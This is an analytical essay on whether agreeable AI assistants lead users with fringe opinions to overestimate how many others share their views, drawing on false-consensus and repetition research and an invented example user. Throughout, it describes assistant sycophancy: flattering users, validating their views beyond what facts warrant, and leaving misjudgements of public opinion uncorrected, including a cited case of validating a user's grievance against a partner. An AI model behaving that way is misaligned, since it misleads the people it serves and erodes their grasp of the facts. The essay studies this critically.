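# Agreeable AI assistants and users' sense of how many people share their views

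## The question and what would have to be true

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Researchers studying its effects have mostly looked at whether agreeable assistants change what people believe or how sure they are of it. They have less often studied whether people who get steady agreement from an assistant come to think that more of the public agrees with them. This question matters most for people with rare opinions, because they have the most room to overestimate how many others share their views.

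In an invented case, Nora thinks her country should abolish cash, and one in ten adults there agrees with her. Over several evenings she discusses the idea with an AI assistant, which compliments her reasoning, supplies further arguments about tax evasion and robbery, and never objects. The hypothesis is that these conversations raise her estimate of how many of her fellow citizens share her view above what it would otherwise have been.

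### Four quantities

Nora thinks her country should abolish cash. Her conviction is how sure she is of that view, perhaps 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her perceived consensus is the share of a stated group that she thinks agrees with her. For example, she might guess that 20 out of 100 adults in her country do. The view's true prevalence is the share of the group that actually holds it, which researchers usually take from a survey. In this example it is 10%.

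Nora's view and her conviction are both about cash, while her perceived consensus is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe. A survey can check her estimate that 20 in 100 people share her view, which is 10 too high, even though it can't settle whether a country ought to abolish cash. We can therefore say she is wrong about public opinion without taking a side on her view. A fringe view here means one that only a small minority of the group holds, and it may well be true.

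The "stated group" is the reference group, and the right answer depends on it. Perhaps 10% of adults in the country would abolish cash, but 60% of people in the online payment technology forum where Nora spends her time would. If she answers "most people agree with me" while thinking of the forum, she is right about the forum but badly wrong about the country. If the question doesn't specify the group, researchers can't tell whether her answer is right.

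Nora's guess of 20 was also too high before she used the assistant. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who reject it do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. An overestimate by someone who uses an assistant is therefore not evidence that the assistant caused it. For the hypothesis to be true, Nora's estimate after the conversations must differ from the one she would have given without them. If she would have guessed 20 either way, the assistant did not contribute to her error.

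### Assistants and the people who use them

The program behind an assistant is a large language model. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment of a word, then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Its reply to Nora depends on that training and on what she has typed, including the opinion she has just revealed. It can produce a warm reply without any information about how many people in her country want to abolish cash.

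Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, contrast impartial advisers with these models, which often flatter users, validate their initial views and offer arguments for the side they already favour. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant or a fair adviser would. An assistant that agrees with a user who correctly states the boiling point of water isn't being sycophantic. The facts don't settle a question such as Nora's, so the comparison there has to be with a fair adviser, who might well like her idea but would surely have mentioned power cuts and people without bank accounts.

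Many people now have conversations in which this could happen. CTV News reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had passed a billion active users by the end of July 2026, after reaching 900 million a week in late February. At the end of September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). According to Conlon and Schwardmann, several competitors report hundreds of millions of users each, and people use these systems for life advice, financial decisions, job searches, medical guidance and legal matters, among other things.

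Totals of this kind don't show how often people discuss opinions with an assistant. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which reports a survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025, gives better evidence. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel and unusually keen users (92.7% had tried an assistant), so a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, cited in the paper, is a safer guide to overall adoption. It found that 58% of the British public had used an assistant and 35% did so at least weekly. Among the panel's weekly users, nearly two thirds turned to assistants "very often" for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts. At least occasionally, 31% of these weekly users sought personal or emotional support, including help with important decisions, and 24.9% had conversations described in the questionnaire as deep and meaningful, on topics such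 as religion, morality, politics and music.

Nora belongs in that last group. If the panel's weekly users resemble the country's, about 9% of the British public has such conversations at least now and then (24.9% of 35%). This figure is crude because some of those people are talking about music, while some people who say they use an assistant only for work will reveal an opinion while drafting an email. Younger users were more likely to have these conversations, with the odds falling by 16% for each additional decade of age, but Enock and Margetts found no significant link with left or right politics. Three quarters of weekly users also said that they don't usually change the tone settings. Most therefore talk to the assistant as its maker ships it, and an experiment with an assistant specially instructed to flatter would not describe their situation.

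### The chain

The hypothesis about Nora is really a chain of four claims:

1. The assistant agrees with the user more than a fair adviser would.
2. The user becomes surer of the view.
3. The user raises the estimate of how many other people hold it.
4. The user speaks or acts on the higher estimate.

Evidence for the first step in this process does not count as evidence for the last, because any step can occur without leading to the next.

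The assistant may agree with Nora without making her more certain of her view. She may have noticed that it also agreed with her brother, who wants to keep cash for ever, and concluded that its agreement means little. She may already have been as sure as she could be. Or the assistant may take her side in tone but mention a fact about rural shops that makes her less certain.

A user can also become more convinced of a view without changing her estimate of how many people share it. Nora might come away thinking that her case is much stronger than she had realised and that hardly anyone has understood it yet. People who take pride in seeing what others miss can become more certain of a view while feeling more alone in holding it. And if Nora has recently read a survey that put support at 10%, good arguments about tax evasion give her no reason to revise that figure, because arguments about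 cash aren't evidence of what the public thinks.

Finally, the estimate can rise without changing what she does. If she would bring the subject up at work only if she thought half her colleagues agreed with her, a rise from 20% to 30% would not get her to speak. Her behavior can also change without a change in the estimate, since people often act on a belief without wondering how many others hold it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to help word a complaint to a romantic partner. The assistant also validates the user's frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner shows no respect, starts an argument, and carries the belief into later decisions about the relationship. Here the assistant's agreement leads to a belief and then to possibly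 damaging actions, without the user estimating public opinion at any point.

There is a further complication, which works in the hypothesis's favour. Nora's estimate could rise directly, with no change in her conviction. She might treat the assistant's agreement as one more vote for her side, or reason that a system whose makers trained it on the writing of millions of people probably reflects what those people think. She can do this and still be exactly 70% sure that cash should go. The total change in her estimate then has two parts:

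change in estimate = (a × b) + d

Here a is how many points the conversations add to her conviction, b is how many points each point of conviction adds to her estimate, and d is how many points the agreement adds to her estimate directly. With invented numbers, if her conviction rises by 15 points and each of those adds a fifth of a point to her estimate, conviction adds 3 points. If the agreement adds another 7 directly, her estimate rises by 10 points to 30%, and conviction accounts for less than a third of the rise. An experiment that measures the change in conviction estimates only a. Her estimate could still rise a lot through d if a is about zero, and even a large a would add nothing to it if b is zero.

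Psychologists have some reason to expect b to be greater than zero. Guingrich and colleagues build on a model in which a person's beliefs, the evidence for them and perceived norms (what the person takes others to expect or do) form a network with ties of varying strength. A change in one part of the network spreads to the parts connected to it, and it spreads further along strong ties than weak ones. Perceived norms are a broader category than perceived consensus, but the same reasoning applies: Nora's view of cash and her sense of what the public thinks about cash are separate but connected. The model doesn't specify how strong that connection is, or whether a conversation with an assistant can change one enough to affect the other.

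Agreeable assistants also talk to the other nine adults in ten, who want to keep cash. Suppose these users guess that 75% of the country agrees with them, when the true figure is 90%. Adding ten points to their estimate would bring it closer to the truth, while adding ten points to Nora's would take it from double the real figure to triple. So an effect that was identical for every user would still make the majority better informed and the fringe worse informed, at least where the majority starts out underestimating its support.

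### Why the estimate matters by itself

Nora's guess about how many people share her view matters even if her opinion of cash is reasonable, because people use such guesses constantly. Someone who knows that only a tenth of the population agrees with her expects to have to explain herself, while someone who thinks she is in the majority expects others to do the explaining, and may find it odd or even suspicious when a shop assistant or a minister disagrees. People also use these guesses to judge what is safe to say aloud. According to the theory of the spiral of silence, those who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer. Wrongly believing that many others agree could presumably make them more willing to speak.

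Overestimating how many people share a view can also lead to bad decisions. Nora might start a petition, stand for the local council, or put her savings into a business that depends on cash disappearing. Whether each is sensible depends far more on how many people agree with her than on how good her arguments are. If she loses a vote, she may also misread the result, since the loss is hard to accept for someone who was sure that most voters agreed with her. A raised estimate may still do some good if the fringe view happens to be right, because a little unfounded confidence about support might get it a hearing that it deserves.

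The remedies also differ. Changing Nora's mind about cash requires arguing with her about it, while showing her a survey may be enough to correct her estimate. She could then go back to 10% and remain just as sure that cash should go.

This hypothesis differs from a more familiar charge against chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a widespread fear that sycophantic advice pushes people towards more extreme versions of what they were already inclined to do. Extremity depends on a person's own position. Nora would become more extreme if she went from wanting to phase cash out over twenty years to wanting to ban it next spring, even if she knew that almost nobody would follow her. She could also keep her original moderate position and come to imagine that half the country shares it.

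The two can still be confused. Suppose that 10% of adults want to abolish cash at some point but only 2% want to do it by next spring. If the conversations move Nora from the first view to the second and she still guesses that 20% agree with her, her overestimate grows from 10 points to 18 only because fewer people hold her new view.

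## How people estimate what others think

People's guesses about public opinion lean towards their own opinions, and did so long before AI assistants existed. In 1931 the psychologists Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating on an exam expected more cheating from other students. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) reported that more than a hundred studies had documented similar patterns. How much an agreeable assistant can add to this tendency depends on how strong it is without one and on what causes it.

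### Holders and rejecters

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the false consensus effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories, 80 students to a story. In the first, a shopper praises a supermarket, learns that a crew has filmed the remarks, and must decide whether to sign a release letting the chain use them in a commercial. In the second, a class votes on whether students will write their term papers alone or in teams of three who share a grade. In the third, a driver with a speeding ticket full of wrong details can pay $20 by mail or contest the charge in court. The fourth concerns a referendum on spending for space exploration. The students first estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then gave their own choice.

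| Choice | Students who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write the paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Cut back space spending | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

The false consensus effect is the gap between the last two columns, which averages about 17 points. Its calculation doesn't use the true figure. In the term paper story, the 64 students who would have written alone guessed that 67.4% of their peers would do the same, about 13 points too low. The 16 who preferred teams guessed that 54.1% would make the same choice, when only 20% did. The story therefore produced a clear false consensus effect even though the majority underestimated its own size.

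Ross and colleagues claim only that people find their own choices less odd than others find them. This can be true of a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers, even though he knows that few of his peers would do the same.

Nora's guess of 20 in 100 doesn't by itself show a false consensus effect. If people who want to keep cash also guess that 20 in 100 would abolish it, then everybody overestimates support for abolition by the same amount, and there is no such effect.

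The false consensus effect is easy to confuse with two other errors. False uniqueness is the mistake of thinking that one's traits or opinions are rarer than they are, and the 64 students who would have written alone made a mild version of it. Pluralistic ignorance is a misjudgement that a whole group shares, whatever its members themselves think or do. Ross and colleagues give the example of child abuse, which abusing and non-abusing parents alike might think rarer than it is. Even then, the false consensus effect would be present if the abusing parents gave a higher estimate than the non-abusing parents.

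Their second study used the students' own characteristics instead of stories. Eighty undergraduates sorted themselves into categories on 35 items and estimated how many "college students in general" belonged in each. An item about President Nixon's impeachment became unusable partway through. On 32 of the other 34, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than the remaining students did. Supporters of women's liberation guessed that 57.3% of students supported it, while the others guessed 33.4%. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade guessed that 63.3% of students agreed, while those who did not expect it guessed 34.6%. The gaps were largest for political expectations of this sort, and no item about everyday activities, such as watching television or playing tennis, produced a significant gap. This is some reason to expect the effect when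 people discuss their opinions with AI assistants.

Answering questions about a story commits people to nothing, so Ross and colleagues finished with a real request. They first had 104 students read about an experimenter who asks people to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that reads "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who said they would do it estimated that 61.4% of their peers would, and those who said they would refuse estimated 30.4%. The experimenters then made the request to 80 other students, of whom 48 agreed. These 48 estimated on average that 62.2% would agree, and the 32 who refused estimated 33.0%. On average, each group thought a clear majority would choose as it had.

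The finding has held up. In 1985, Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect, according to the teaching review *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári. In 2018, Klein and colleagues successfully repeated the work of Ross and colleagues as part of Many Labs 2, a large replication project. The effect also appears beyond undergraduates. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political insiders saw the public's views as similar to their own, even though their jobs presumably require some sense of public opinion.

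The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask. Krueger and Clement note that earlier studies found smaller effects when the reference group was broad, when people judged many items, and when they gave their own answer before estimating other people's. The effect should therefore be smaller when Nora estimates the views of all the adults in her country than when she estimates those of her colleagues.

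### Why the guesses lean

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes, which probably work together. One is that most of us spend our time with people who share our background, interests and values, so the opinions we hear are a poor sample of the country's. Even someone who remembered and counted those opinions perfectly would get the wrong answer. Forums and news feeds can skew the sample further.

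People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Their own choice and their reasons for it come to mind more easily than the reasons somebody might have for doing the opposite.

A less obvious cause is that people interpret the same question differently without noticing. A student asked to wear the sandwich board might imagine friends jeering at him as he walks across campus. He then refuses, and assumes other students will too because he imagines them facing the same jeers. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect is larger on questions that leave more room for interpretation, which supports this account. To Nora, "abolish cash" might mean a slow transition with free bank accounts for everyone, and she may be right that plenty of people would accept that. The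 survey respondents who said no may have pictured shops turning pensioners away next month.

People may also have a motive for seeing their choices as common. It is more comfortable to think of a choice as what any normal person would do in the circumstances than as a sign of something peculiar about oneself. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Ross and colleagues said that their experiments could not show whether people bend their private estimates for this reason. In one version of the explanation, people adjust their estimate of what is common to fit a choice they have already made. The effect should then be larger when people choose first and estimate second, but Mullen and colleagues found no support for that.

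People's estimates of what others think can also shape their own opinions, whereas all of these causes assume that the opinion comes first. Ross and colleagues conceded that some students may have agreed to wear the board because they thought most others would. *Beliefs about Childhood Vaccination in the United States* similarly describes how people tend to class a claim as a fact when they believe that nearly everyone agrees with it. A correlation between people's views and their estimates can't show which influenced the other.

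An agreeable assistant would affect some of these causes more than others. It can't change who Nora's friends are, but it can give her arguments for abolition that come to mind more easily later. It can also adopt her reading of the question without mentioning that other people understand it differently.

### One's own view as evidence

One explanation is that the lean is partly sensible. Nora is a member of the public, so her opinion is a small piece of evidence about what the public thinks, and she has reason to use it. Krueger and Clement credit this defence chiefly to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who in 1989 reanalysed the data from Ross's experiments, and to Hoch, who argued in 1987 that projecting their views onto others often makes people more accurate.

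The argument is easiest to follow with an urn. Suppose it contains 100 chips, each either red or blue, and that every mixture from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely. Before anyone draws a chip, the best estimate of the share of blue is 50%. Now somebody draws one and it is blue. An urn with only red chips is no longer possible, and every mostly blue mixture has become more likely than it was. The probability that exactly 80 of the chips are blue, for instance, rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158. If we average over all the mixtures, weighting each by its new probability, the estimate comes to 67%. For a large population the whole calculation reduces to a short formula:

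estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of people whose views a person knows, counting herself, and k is the number of them who are in favour. Someone who knows only her own view has n = 1. If she is in favour, k = 1 and she should estimate that 2/3 of the population, or 67%, is too. If she is against, k = 0 and she should estimate 1/3, or 33%. This gap of 33 points is larger than the average gap in the four stories or with the sandwich boards. Neither person has reasoned badly, though at least one of them must be wrong about the population.

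The gap shrinks quickly once they know about other people. Suppose Nora also learns the opinions of 20 random adults, two of whom would abolish cash. With her own opinion included, n = 21 and k = 3, so her estimate should be 4/23, about 17%. Someone who wants to keep cash and knows the same 20 opinions has k = 2 and should estimate 3/23, about 13%. Each of them gives their own view the same weight as any other person's.

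The formula also assumes that, before considering anybody's opinion, a person thinks 1% support is as likely as 99%. That is reasonable for an urn but much less so for a proposal that hardly any politician has endorsed. Suppose Nora starts out expecting 10% support, about as firmly as if she had asked ten people and found one supporter. Her own view should then raise her estimate only to 2/11, or 18%.

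People can reasonably treat their own views as some evidence of what others think, but researchers dispute whether they give those views too much weight. Krueger and Clement call this excess weight the "truly false consensus effect". In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't. To test whether the students gave their own views too much weight, Krueger and Clement compared each student's errors with that student's own answers. A student who gave her own views the right weight should be no more likely to overestimate agreement with statements she endorsed than with those she rejected. The students were more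 likely to overestimate agreement with statements they endorsed, although the average correlation between their answers and their errors was a modest 0.16.

Krueger and Clement warned some of these students about the bias and asked them to allow for it. Others saw the correct percentage after every estimate, and a further group got both. None of this significantly reduced the bias. Seeing the correct percentages cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19, but it did so by making the guesses less extreme.

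In the same experiment, the small correlation between the students' estimates and the truth almost disappeared when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. This supports Dawes and Hoch, since it was projection that made the estimates accurate at all. But students with unusual answers projected just as much as students with typical ones, apparently because they didn't know they were unusual. Projection misleads such people even though it helps those with typical views, so excess projection was greatest among the students whose answers were least representative.

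Krueger and Clement then tested how much weight people give their own answers compared with other people's. In one experiment, 97 students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how one other person, supposedly picked at random, had responded. Both answers are equally good evidence of how many people agree, but the student's own answer shifted their estimate by 21 points and the other person's by less than 10.

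Another 222 students read about the sandwich-board request and estimated how many people would comply. They then imagined meeting one, three and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. At first, students who would have agreed themselves guessed about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. Krueger and Clement calculated that after 20 unanimous others, a student's own choice justified a gap of 4.55 points, but the actual gap was still 14.89. Both groups also gave the evidence far too little weight. After 20 agreements out of 20, the formula gives about 95%, while the willing students guessed 67% and the unwilling ones 52%.

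The students were not paid for these guesses, which were about people they only imagined meeting. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, the economists Engelmann and Strobel (2001) paid participants for accurate guesses about real choices. Sixteen participants at a time made simple decisions, such as whether to take their payment at once or a month later with 10% interest. In half of the rounds, they saw the decisions of four randomly chosen participants and then guessed those of the remaining eleven. When they had this information, they put less weight on their own choice than on the others', which is the reverse of a truly false consensus.

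Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, went on to show that a small change can bring the bias back. Their 128 participants, most of them economics students in Bonn, played in groups of four. Each started with 10 euros and chose whether to hold a lottery, which took 2 euros from every member of the group and gave 10 to one of them at random. They then guessed how many of the twelve people in the other three groups had chosen a lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right. Some participants saw how many lotteries their own group had chosen. Others saw only their own winnings, from which they could work out the same number. For example, someone who had chosen a lottery and ended up with 16 euros could infer that exactly one other member had too.

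People who chose a lottery can be compared with people who didn't only in groups whose members chose differently. Among participants who saw the number, those who had chosen a lottery gave lower estimates than those who hadn't in seven of the nine such groups. Among participants who had to work out the number, those who had chosen a lottery gave higher estimates in all ten such groups. Participants who had to work it out also decided faster, in 59 seconds on average compared with 77, which suggests that most of them never attempted the inference. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people neglect information that takes effort to retrieve, and that self-centredness is not the problem. Although showing the number removed the bias, only six of the 48 participants who saw it were exactly right, compared with ten of the 48 who did not.

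The paid experiments are the better evidence about what people can do. But in ordinary life, nobody pays Nora to be right about public opinion or gives her a random sample of it. She would have to piece together what other people think from years of scattered remarks, headlines and election results. Her position is closer to that of the participants who saw only their winnings.

### When few people share the view

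Most of these experiments concerned choices that a large minority or a majority makes. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025), in *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, studied opinions much further from the mainstream. Across eight studies with 4,181 US adults, they asked about conspiracy claims, for example that the Apollo moon landings were fake, and had participants estimate how many others agreed with them. As Pennycook, in *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, a summary for a talk, puts it, conspiracy beliefs were in the majority only 12% of the time across 150 questions, while believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. They overestimated agreement more than fourfold. (The 12% is a share of questions. It doesn't mean that 12% of people believed the average claim, though some press accounts read it that way.)

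Slashdot's *Conspiracy Theorists Don't Realize They're On the Fringe*, a news item about the study, reports that 8% of participants believed the shooting at Sandy Hook, an elementary school in Connecticut, was staged, and that these participants estimated that 61% of people agreed with them.

These believers overestimated agreement even among people unlike themselves. Pennycook and colleagues asked them about supporters of the opposing political party, and Dolan (2025), in *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*, reports that believers lowered their estimates somewhat for this group but still put them far too high. This matters because believers may otherwise have been thinking of people like themselves. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* found that people who endorse conspiracy items tend to say that similar people endorse them too, which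 could be correct.

Careless answers are a more serious worry. In any online survey a few people click at random, and when only 8% endorse a claim, random clickers can make up a good part of the 8%. Their estimates would average around 50%, which would pull the believers' average up. Random clicking can't fully explain the high average, since 61% is higher than 50%, but the error among sincere believers in a very rare claim is harder to measure than the headline figure suggests. The sampling may also bias the result in the other direction. Dolan points out that the participants came from online platforms, which the most distrustful people probably avoid.

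Under the urn formula, someone who knew only their own view could justifiably estimate that 67% of people share it, and so would always expect to be in the majority. The believers' estimate of 61% is close to that, even though they also know other people. To reach 61% from a sample of 20 acquaintances, a believer would need 12 of them to agree (14/23), whereas a random 20 would contain one or two who did. Either these believers have very unusual acquaintances or they make little use of what they know about everyone else. Both are plausible, and we can't tell from these figures which matters more.

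Pennycook and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is part of the explanation. They gave participants tests of numeracy and perception, including one with images so hard to make out that the answers were mostly guesses, and asked how well they thought they had done. People who overrated their performance were more likely to believe conspiracy claims, and overconfident believers overestimated agreement the most. But confidence in one's own abilities is different from conviction about a particular claim, so these results don't show how much Nora's estimate would rise if she became surer about cash.

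Even people who thought scientists were hiding a flat Earth believed they were in the majority. Pennycook told Dolan that the findings go against the common picture of conspiracy theorists who know their beliefs are fringe and revel in it. Some people who pride themselves on seeing what others miss surely do grow more certain while feeling more alone, the possibility raised earlier, but they don't seem to be typical.

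A believer who guesses 61% already thinks most people agree with him, without any help from a chatbot. If he counts the assistant as one more person on his side, the formula raises his estimate from 14/23 to 15/24, which adds less than 2 percentage points to an error of 53. Nora, with her 20 random acquaintances, starts from a far more accurate estimate, and hers would rise by more than 3 points, from 4/23 to 5/24. If agreement works in this way, it should distort the estimates of people who roughly know where they stand more than those of people who are already far off.

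For the second kind of person, the assistant may do more to distort the estimate by leaving the error uncorrected than by adding to it. The paid participants in Bonn readily corrected their guesses when they saw the relevant number, even if they had already committed to an estimate. If someone said that most people know Sandy Hook was staged, a fair adviser would mention that hardly anybody thinks so. An assistant that goes along with the remark could leave that person's estimate 50 points further from the truth than a correction would have, even without raising it.

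## How one agreeing voice can pass for many

An assistant that never corrects Nora does not change her estimate of public support. To raise that estimate, its agreement would have to affect her somewhat like agreement from several people, even though it comes from one program. Psychologists have tested something similar with human speakers and found that one person who keeps repeating an opinion can make it seem more popular.

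### One speaker, three statements

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) told 177 students about five New Jersey homeowners who had met to discuss whether the state should set land aside as open space. Some students read one statement in favour, from a homeowner named Jim. Others read three statements in favour, one each from Jim, Mark and John. The rest read the same three statements, all under Jim's name. Everyone then estimated what percentage of New Jersey homeowners supported the idea.

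| What the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One statement from Jim | 56.9% |
| Three statements from Jim | 66.0% |
| One statement each from Jim, Mark and John | 72.2% |

Hearing from Jim three times instead of once raised the estimate by 9 points, while hearing from two more homeowners raised it by 15. Repetition therefore had about 60% of the effect of real additional support. Weaver and colleagues put the influence of one person speaking three times at 90% of that of three people speaking once each, but this figure seems to come from comparing the raw estimates (66.0 is 91% of 72.2). By that measure, a single statement from Jim would already have 79% of the influence of three people.

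When asked how many homeowners they had read statements from, 137 of the 177 students answered correctly, and the pattern was the same among them, so the students had not simply mistaken Jim for several people. Repetition also affected advice in a second experiment, in which 60 students imagined themselves as consultants helping the music company Napster choose a chief executive. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to recommend an outsider averaged 3.45 after one statement from one employee and 4.55 after three statements, whether these came from one employee or from three.

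These students may have reasoned that Jim kept making his point because he could tell the group agreed with him. To remove such clues, Weaver and colleagues dropped the group discussion. They showed 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party, who wanted the party to take a more moderate position on reproductive rights. Some students saw the email three times on the same page, apparently because of a software error. Those students estimated that 44.2% of party members wanted a more moderate position, compared with 38.3% among students who saw the email once. The difference remained among the 271 students who knew how many people had written and whether the messages were identical. An accidental copy is not evidence of what party members think, so the students can't have reached the higher figure by reasoning.

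The researchers attribute this effect to familiarity. Each time people read an opinion, it becomes easier to bring to mind, so it feels familiar when they are later asked how common it is. They take that feeling as a sign of popularity, because an opinion usually feels familiar when many people have voiced it. But it feels much the same when one person has voiced it many times.

To test this, Weaver and colleagues had 196 students read either one or three of Jim's statements and then decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. Students who had read three statements recognised words such as "tree" and "nature" 64 milliseconds faster than unrelated words, compared with 22 milliseconds for those who had read one. Students who recognised the related words faster also tended to give higher estimates of support. But when the researchers controlled for recognition speed,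 the link between repetition and the estimates fell only from 0.17 to 0.14. Either reaction times are a poor measure of familiarity, or something other than familiarity explains most of the effect.

Repetition seems less likely to mislead people who already know where a group stands, at least at first. In another experiment, 110 Harvard students read one or three statements from a party member who wanted a more moderate line on abortion. When he belonged to the invented Belgian party, repetition raised their estimate of support within the party from 42.7% to 62.8%. When he was a Republican, it made no significant difference (43.0% and 39.3%), presumably because the students knew roughly what Republicans thought.

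The protection may not last. Princeton has no law or business school, and its students generally preferred that. Weaver and colleagues showed 196 of them statements in favour of founding such schools. One person's repetition did not affect students who gave their estimates straight away. Others first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article. They rated student support at 4.37 out of 7 if one person had made the case three times, and at 3.55 if that person had made it once. The researchers think the sense of familiarity outlasted the memory of its source. A single experiment with a five-minute delay is limited evidence, but if they are right, Nora's estimate could be unchanged when she closes the chat and then rise over the following days. A study that measured her estimate only immediately after the chat would miss this.

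Over a longer period, Nora might also lose track of who said what. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Rothbart and others in which people learned 16 or 64 facts, some of which were repeated, about the members of a group. People who learned 16 could keep repeated information about one person separate from their impression of the group, but for those who learned 64, the repetition affected their impression of everyone. After months of talking about cash with colleagues, relatives and an assistant, she may remember an argument about robberies without remembering that only the assistant made it.

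The effect should be weaker for Nora and her assistant, for two reasons. Jim is a New Jersey homeowner, so his opinion is a little evidence of what New Jersey homeowners think, but the assistant is not an adult in Nora's country, so its opinion doesn't count in the same way. The students were also reading opinions on subjects most of them had hardly considered, whereas Nora has been thinking about cash for months. An assistant that repeats her own opinion can't make it much more familiar to her, though it could have more effect by giving her arguments she hasn't come across.

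Some evidence also suggests that people discount a single repetitive source when forming their own opinions. In a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, as Weaver and colleagues recount it, students were no more persuaded by three arguments for compulsory exams from one fellow student than by just one. Harkins and Petty didn't ask participants how many other students favoured the exams. Weaver and colleagues suspect that participants' estimates would not have changed either, since they probably knew that their peers hated the idea.

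### Like-minded surroundings

Outside the laboratory, people who hear a lot of agreement usually hear it from many voices over a long time, as members of extremist forums do. *Computer-Mediated False Consensus* (Wojcieszak, 2011) draws on a 2005 survey of active members of ten neo-Nazi forums, 112 of whom answered in full. The survey asked what percentage of Americans thought the country had "gone too far in pushing equal rights". On average they guessed 50%, when a national poll had found 44%. But the most active members overestimated by 21 points more than the least active, even after Wojcieszak adjusted for how extreme their views were and for age, education, sex and income. She had first reported this result in 2008, along with a similar survey of radical environmentalist forums, where more active members did not overestimate significantly more than less active ones.

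The survey can't show whether the forums raised anyone's estimate because, as Wojcieszak points out, people who already misjudge public opinion may be the most drawn to such forums. Also, 44% of Americans held the opinion in question, so it was far from fringe. The survey did include fringe opinions, such as deporting all non-white people, but only to measure how extreme each member was. The results therefore provide little evidence of how forum members judge support for their rarest views.

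An experiment can show the direction of causation. Luzsa and Mayr (2021), in *False Consensus in the Echo Chamber*, asked 207 young Germans for their opinions on nine topics, such as legalising marijuana, and then showed them four short news messages on each. Some participants saw only messages that agreed with the opinion they had just given, while others saw only messages that disagreed. Everyone then estimated public support for each position. The false consensus effect, the gap between the estimates made by people for and against a position, was 15.4 points after agreeing messages and 10.1 points after disagreeing ones.

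That 5.3-point gap combines the leanings of both sides. If we divide it evenly between them, the average participant's estimate of support for their own side was about 2.6 points higher after 36 agreeing messages than after 36 disagreeing ones. The effect is real but modest. Because the experiment had no balanced feed for comparison, we can't tell whether agreeing messages raised the estimates, disagreeing messages lowered them, or both.

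Luzsa and Mayr also varied the number of "likes" on each message. When the likes favoured the participants' own opinions, the gap was about 5 points narrower, even though several hundred likes on an agreeable message might seem better evidence of popularity than the message itself. In an earlier experiment with 331 participants, favourable likes widened the gap for people with little interest in a topic and narrowed it for people with a lot. The researchers suspect that participants noticed the one-sided numbers and thought someone was trying to manipulate them, though the same people seem not to have been suspicious of the one-sided messages.

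Ordinary social media use is more weakly linked to false consensus than students expect. Bunker and Varnum (2021), in *How strong is the association between social media use and false consensus?*, asked 456 students and 345 online workers how much time they spent on social media each day. They measured false consensus as Krueger and Clement did, by correlating each person's own answers with that person's errors in estimating others' answers. Across both samples, the correlation between time on social media and false consensus was 0.12. Another 804 students guessed, on average, that it would be 0.39. Squaring these correlations shows that social media use accounts for between 1% and 2% of the differences between people in false consensus, compared with about 15% if the students' guess were right.

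The link was also no stronger for political attitudes than for personality traits such as reliability, which would be odd if political agreement in people's feeds caused it. Bunker and Varnum measured hours of use, not how much agreement people encountered, so a feed that agreed with everything might have a larger effect. Even so, most people overestimated the effect of social media, which was also supposed to surround them with agreement, by a factor of three, and their intuitions about chatbots may be no more accurate.

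### Four ways an assistant might do it

An assistant could raise Nora's estimate of how many people share her view by making the view more familiar, by seeming to summarize public opinion, by remarking that many people agree with her, or by taking the place of people who would have disagreed. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from human speakers, forums and news feeds, so applying it to assistants takes some guesswork.

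An assistant could easily make Nora's opinion feel more familiar to her. It might restate the opinion at the start of a reply and then offer three versions of the same argument, much as Jim did. Weaver and colleagues tested this effect with statements from people, and it may be different when the reader knows that a machine wrote the statements.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 language models, most of them now old, whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. On average, the two answers differed only about 10% of the time. In one exception, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 people who rated it did. If a model's own answer usually matches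 its guess about the majority, a user has some reason to treat its answer as that guess.

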